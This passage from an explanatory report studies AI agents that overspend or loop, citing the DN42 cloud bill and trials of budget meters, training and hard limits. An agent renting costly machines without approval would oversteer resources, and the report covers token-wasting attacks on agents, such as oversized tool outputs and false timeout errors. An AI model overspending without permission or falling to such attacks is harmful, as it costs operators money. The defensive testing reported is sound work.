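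### Large bills with other causes

An agent can overspend before anything has failed. In May 2026, an agent scanning DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practice internet routing, ran up an Amazon cloud bill of \$6,531.30 in 24 hours. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the agent's encounter with the network. *AI Agent Blows \$6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent rented five machines, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 gigabytes of memory. A server costing \$5 to \$10 a month could have done the job. The agent had no spending cap and didn't need a person's approval to rent the machines. Amazon later reduced the bill to \$1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations.

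The size of the machines probably doesn't explain the whole bill. Divided across five machines and 24 hours, the bill comes to \$54 per machine per hour, many times the usual price for machines of that size. Data traffic or other services may have cost more than the machines. One section of Lan Tian's post is titled "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (data leaving Amazon's network), so people on DN42 may have raised the bill deliberately.

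Part of the job may also have been impossible. Lan Tian's post includes a calculation for scanning fd00::/8, a block of $2^{120}$ addresses. At a billion addresses a second, a full scan would take about 42 billion billion years, so larger machines would make no practical difference. The post then covers what the agent actually scanned, which was presumably much less.

A limit on retries would not have prevented this bill, because an agent can rent five machines with a few successful tool calls. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points out that limits on the cost of model calls would not have prevented it either. The charges were for computers and other infrastructure, which Lin and colleagues count as part of the external budget, so a spending cap has to cover the account where the agent incurs those charges.

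In another case, the agent may have worked longer than its owner expected. Fortune (2026) interviewed Jenkins, a chief executive whose agent spent \$1,000 over a weekend. Jenkins called the amount "pretty annoying" and described the agent as "cooking away", which suggests steady activity rather than repeated failure. An enforced cap below \$1,000 would have stopped the agent sooner, but it might also have interrupted useful work.

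A thief can run up a similar bill even when no agent has malfunctioned. InfoQ discusses \$14,000 in charges for Claude use through Amazon's cloud in connection with a stolen access key. An invoice shows how much was used and when, but not whether the usage came from a stuck agent, a busy one, or a thief.

### What a case report can establish

Shapira and colleagues justify their method by pointing out that one well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. They state that they did not aim to estimate how often agents fail. Their researchers were also trying to cause failures, so even a count of their successes would be a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use.

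Larger collections have the same limitation. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* describes 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The rate would be about 1 in 5,300 if these came from a million runs, and about 1 in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Nobody knows the number of runs, and the collection covers damage of any kind, so it can't give a rate for runaway loops.

Public cases are probably unusual, because a \$50,000 bill attracts attention while an agent that wastes \$3 overnight may go unnoticed. Companies also have reasons to keep expensive failures private, so the public cases may be a small part of the total. Mandiant, Cyera and Waxell sell security or software services, so they have an interest in publicizing failures that their products might prevent.

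Outsiders can't always check the details. Churchill, for instance, doesn't name the financial-services company. Even direct observers can be wrong. The owner who shut down Flux had access to the conversation but mistook it for an endless loop.

A case report can be better evidence that a safeguard was missing than of why the model behaved as it did. If an agent made 15,000 calls, no limit of 200 calls was in force, whatever the reason for the calls. To find out why the agent kept going, an investigator would need the transcript and would first check whether it contained any record of the spending.

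Even a full transcript may not show whether an agent considered waste before it acted. Shapira and colleagues published their agents' Discord conversations, which show that Ash could describe the waste its scripts might cause. But Ash did so only after the researcher asked, when the scripts were already running, so its answer doesn't show whether the possible waste affected its decision to start them.

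## Trials of remedies: meters, penalties and hard limits

Trying a remedy can also test a suspected cause. If agents spend differently once they can see their budget, the lack of that information was part of the problem. If they don't, something else must be wrong. Hard limits reveal less about the cause because they end a run regardless of why the agent kept retrying.

### Showing search agents their budget

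*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a meter called Budget Tracker on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. At the start of a run, the harness gives the agent brief guidelines for using its tools at different budget levels. After each tool result, the harness adds the number of searches and page visits used and remaining, with an instruction to make the best use of them.

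With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the meter raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. The gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, and some were within the normal variation between runs. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions.

| Limit per tool | Meter | Accuracy | Average searches | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
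|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents | 76 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that an agent with the meter and a limit of 10 was about as accurate as one with no meter and a limit of 100, and cost 31% less. But when both agents had a limit of 10, the one with the meter spent 31% more than the one without. It searched slightly more and opened almost twice as many pages.

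The agents without a meter stopped early. Allowed 100 searches, they made 14 on average, then stopped because they thought they had an answer or were stuck. The meter changed their behavior, so missing information was part of the reason they made too little effort. On a question that the agent can't answer, searching more in response to the meter would only add to the cost. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the numbers from that of the guidelines and the instruction.

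Liu and colleagues then built a fuller system, BATS, around the meter. When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks it against each condition in the question. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, it accepts the answer, continues in the same direction or changes direction. If it keeps working, the raw transcript is replaced with a short summary that includes the causes of failure.

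With Gemini 2.5 Pro and the same limits, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary agent. Part of the gain came from extra attempts, because BATS normally continues until it has used up the budget for one of its tools. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, its accuracy was 18.7%. BATS can abandon an unpromising search, but it doesn't assess whether a question is worth the rest of the budget.

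### Token countdowns in commercial models

The token countdown in newer Claude models is also a meter. Anthropic intends it to help the model finish in an orderly way, for example by summarizing its findings before the tokens run out. The documentation includes no measurements of its effect on spending or success.

The countdown's effect on a failing task would depend on the total the developer chooses. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens a sample of tasks uses without a countdown, then starting with the 99th percentile, a total that only 1% of tasks exceed. With a total that high, an agent on an infeasible task could use as many tokens as one of the most demanding feasible tasks before the countdown reached zero.

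The countdown can also restart. It covers the work that follows one user message, so a user who replies "Continue" after the tokens run out gives the agent a new budget, though for now the earlier conversation still counts against it. The countdown also returns to its full total if the developer's own program shortens the transcript without passing on how many tokens remain. A long retry loop may need its transcript shortened several times, and such a program would restore the full budget each time.

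A separate setting, `max_tokens`, strictly limits how much the model can write, but only in a single request. If it is set to 64,000 tokens, a loop of 100 requests could still generate 6.4 million.

A countdown might also make a model stop too early. The sample prompt mentioned earlier tells Claude not to end a task early because context is running out, which suggests that Anthropic has seen or expects this reaction. The evidence is indirect because the prompt concerns the context window rather than a task budget.

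### Rewards that shrink with each step

A visible price doesn't help an agent that misjudges its chance of success. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave agents an estimate of that chance as well as the price. In their coding task, an agent must read a data file whose format it doesn't know. It can run small tests to learn the format, or run its full program and see whether it works. If it makes $U$ tests and $C$ full runs before answering, its reward is

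$$R = d_u^{\,U}\, d_c^{\,C}$$

for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. The discounts $d_u$ and $d_c$ lie between 0 and 1, so every extra step makes success worth less.

A version of Pandora's box shows why the agent needs to know both its chance of being right and how much checking would reduce the reward. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that it is in the left one. If it chooses now, it gets 0.7 of the prize on average. If it looks inside one box first, it will know where the prize is, but the prize is multiplied by a discount. It should look first if the discount is 0.9, which is more than 0.7, and choose immediately if the discount is 0.5.

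For factual questions, where the agent could answer from memory or search first, Ding and colleagues asked the model to estimate its confidence in its answer. They corrected this estimate using the model's record on other questions, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. For the coding task, a small separate model estimated the file's likely format from its name. They then put these estimates in the agent's prompt.

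The comparison agents also knew the discounts but didn't receive the estimates. Ding and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with the discounted reward did not teach these agents to act optimally, and that agents trained with the estimates did notably better. When the probabilities were in the prompt, even Qwen3-8B could follow the best policy in the box problem. The comparison agents lacked information about their chance of success rather than their spending.

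This reward encourages an agent to finish quickly but gives it no reason to quit. With a discount of 0.95 per step, success after 40 steps still earns 0.13, while quitting earns nothing, so an agent with any chance of success would do better to continue. A reward that subtracts a penalty for each step would make quitting worthwhile, because a long failed run would score below zero.

*Timely Machine* (2026) applies a similar idea to wall-clock time. Its training method, Timely-RL, first trains the model on examples, then uses reinforcement learning with time constraints. Models trained this way finished on time notably more often than models trained only on the examples. Reinforcement learning without time constraints did not produce comparable behavior, as one would expect if the usual reward gives a model no reason to save time. Gains in accuracy depended on the benchmark's difficulty. As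 with AgentTime, finishing on time doesn't show that a model would abandon an infeasible task early.

### Turning repeated calls into training data

DeLoop, a training method from Chen and colleagues, targets repetition directly. In one of their runs, Qwen3-8B had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same location each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. It marked the server later in the run.

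In the resulting training pair, the repeated search is the rejected action and the later marking step is the preferred one. A program finds these pairs by comparing calls and results, so nobody has to label the right action or check whether the run succeeded. About 83% of the 8,000 pairs used to train Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

The model then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization. Let $x$ be the transcript before the repeat, $y^+$ the preferred action and $y^-$ the rejected one. If $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the original model, training minimizes

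$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. When the model only imitated the preferred actions, 37.7% of its runs still contained a loop, compared with 6.1% for DeLoop, which also learns from the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each repeated call brought the rate down to 15.0%.

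Chen and colleagues compared six models, each with a harness that summarized older text. Before training, runs with loops failed more often than runs without them in all six. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. The loops may not have caused these differences, since difficult tasks can lead to both loops and failure.

Training gives better evidence about whether loops cause failure. Qwen3-8B succeeded hardly more often after training removed most of its loops, so they were probably more a symptom of failure than a cause. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 45.1% to 52.3%, and Qwen3-32B's rose by about as much. Loops may have prevented some successes in these larger models, although the training could also have helped in other ways.

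The savings were clearer. Training cut Qwen3-8B's average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7 and its token use by 47%. On the 164 tasks that the trained model answered within four steps on average, both models succeeded 30.1% of the time, but the original model took 13.0 steps and the trained model took 2.7.

Much of this change came from ending tasks sooner. Chen and colleagues returned the model, before and after training, to 250 points where an agent had repeated itself. Training raised the share of cases where it gave a final answer from 3.6% to 24.0%, but it chose the step that had originally broken the loop about as often as before.

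Training can also remove useful steps along with the loops. With a higher learning rate, only 0.7% of runs contained a loop, but the average run lasted 1.6 steps and success fell to 19.3%. Even with the standard version, repeated calls that returned new information, such as checking a server after changing it, fell from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%.

### What hard limits catch and miss

A hard limit doesn't require the model to behave differently, but it has to measure the right thing. For each common type of limit, the table gives one case it would catch and one it would miss.

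| Limit | How it works | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap | Ends the run after a set number of steps | A coding agent that reruns an unreliable test until morning | The bisheng search loop, which a framework may count as a single step |
| Duplicate-call detection | Blocks an exact repeat, or ends the run after several | The office agent that sent the same malformed save request five times | An agent that rewords a failing search each time |
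| Timeout on each tool call | Cancels a call that takes too long | A database query that takes ten minutes to fail | Thousands of failing calls that each finish quickly |
| Circuit breaker | Blocks a tool for a while after several failures in a row | A formatting tool that keeps failing on a corrupted record | An altered tool that requires ever more calls but never returns an error |
| Spending cap on the model | Stops further requests once the recorded cost reaches a limit | The market-survey agent with a ten-cent budget | The five large machines rented to scan DN42 |

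A developer can also put a timeout on the whole run, but that may stop the run far too late. At the accounting agent's average rate, a half-hour limit would have allowed at least 7,500 calls, costing about \$25,000.

A circuit breaker suits temporary faults because it usually lets a test call through after a wait. If the call succeeds, the agent can use the tool again. With a lasting fault, the breaker prevents most of the wasted calls, but the agent may keep trying to use the tool. The harness therefore also needs a rule for ending the run or alerting a person.

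Duplicate detection has to allow for useful repeats. The coding agent OpenHands treats a run as stuck only after the same action has returned the same result four times. Looser matching would catch agents that make small changes to a failing call, but it would also interrupt good runs. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, when it kept its full transcript, made near-duplicate calls in 76% of tasks, and that runs with these calls succeeded more often than runs without them.

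### Budgets that retries can't renew

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, combined several limits in one harness to protect agents from attacks that waste tokens. The harness works as follows:

1. It divides the job into fixed subtasks, and the agent can't add new ones.
2. It gives each subtask a token budget once, based on how much similar tasks used in normal runs. Retrying or making a new plan doesn't renew the budget.
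3. Before each request to the model, it reserves the most tokens that the request could use. If the budget can't cover that amount, it doesn't send the request. Afterwards it returns whatever the model didn't use.
4. It checks outside records, such as an order database, to see whether the subtask is complete, and does not rely on the agent's own report.
5. If the budget runs out or the agent makes no progress, it interrupts the subtask. It can then restart the work with a clean transcript, at most three times per run. Restarts draw on a separate reserve of 10% of the total budget, which nothing can refill.

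At every moment, the total budget $H$ is the sum of the tokens spent $S$, the tokens reserved for current requests $P$ and the tokens still available $A$:

$$H = S + P + A.$$

A request can't use more than its reservation, so $S$ can never exceed $H$. This prevents small overruns like the one in Avilla's tutorial.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested the harness on 127 tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, banks and phone companies. They compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks, step cap and deadline but none of the new controls. Without an attack, the controls had little effect. When running Qwen3.8-Flash, both versions completed 76% of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. The next table shows the results for Qwen3.8-Flash under the strongest version of each attack.

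| Attack | Tokens per task without the defense | Tokens per task with it | Saving | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool returns 512 KiB of repetitive text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower with the defense |
| Up to four 128 KiB messages enter the transcript | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% without, 43% with |
| Four tool calls return false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% without, 48% with |

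The attack with false errors is the closest to a failing operation, and the defense saved the least against it. It was also a mild test, since the four errors added only 38,900 tokens to the unprotected agent's normal use. The defense removed 29% of that increase. A tool that never recovered could waste far more tokens, and the fixed budget might then save much more. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the saving at the same level was about 8%, but the defense lowered the success rate.

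A limit can reduce total token use but increase the tokens used per completed task. In the attack with added messages, the defense cut token use by 22.5%, but about a quarter fewer tasks succeeded. The average number of tokens per completed task therefore rose slightly, from about 482,000 to 495,000.

The restarts prevented much larger losses. Across all levels of the false-error attack, the protected agent completed 55% of tasks with restarts and 31% without them. Under the other two attacks, the rate fell from around 60% with restarts to just over 20% without them. Ending a run at the first sign of trouble would have left many tasks unfinished that the agent could still complete. However, the method works only if the developer can divide the task in advance and there is a reliable way to check each part, which is rare in open-ended research.

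### Testing the three explanations on the same tasks

Meters and countdowns address the possibility that an agent lacks information about the time and money it has used. Training with a penalty addresses the possibility that it has the relevant information but doesn't act on it. Hard limits address the lack of anything outside the model to end the run. Some remedies combine these approaches. For example, the harness can end a run when the model answers "impossible", so the model judges whether the task can be done and the harness decides whether to stop.

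Most of these trials used different models and tasks, so their results don't show which remedy works best. Chen and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they tested several kinds of remedy on Qwen3-8B with the same 300 tasks. The information in this case was a record of past calls rather than of time or money. The harness summarized older text in every row except the second.

| Remedy | Explanation it addresses | Runs with a loop | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
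|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.3% | 25.1% | 23,900 |
| Keep the full transcript | The agent can't see the facts | 29.0% | 31.7% | 24,300 |
| Add a list of past actions to the summary | The agent can't see the facts | 62.7% | 23.3% | 24,500 |
| Remind the agent when it is stuck | It sees the facts but doesn't act on them | 58.7% | 23.7% | 23,200 |
| Train with DeLoop | It sees the facts but doesn't act on them | 6.1% | 25.9% | 12,700 |
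| Block exact repeats | Nothing outside the model intervenes | 46.7%, including blocked calls | 25.3% | 24,900 |
| End the run when the agent is stuck | Nothing outside the model intervenes | 57.3% | 21.7% | 21,600 |

Keeping the full transcript halved the share of runs with a loop, so missing information caused some of the repetition. But the agent still looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see every earlier call and result. Training reduced the rate much further, even though the harness kept summarizing. This model's failure to use the information it had was therefore also an important cause.

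The blocker prevented most repeated calls from running, but the agent still asked to rerun an earlier call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The blocker saved no tokens because the model had to write each request before the harness could refuse it.

Ending stuck runs cut token use by 10% but lost 14% of the successes, so the average token use per completed task rose. This result comes from a single set of runs, and the loss was about ten tasks, so chance could account for some of the difference.

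In the one set of runs that combined training and blocking, the trained model proposed few repeated calls and the blocker stopped most of them. Only 1.3% of runs contained a repeated call that got past the blocker, and the agent completed 27.7% of its tasks.
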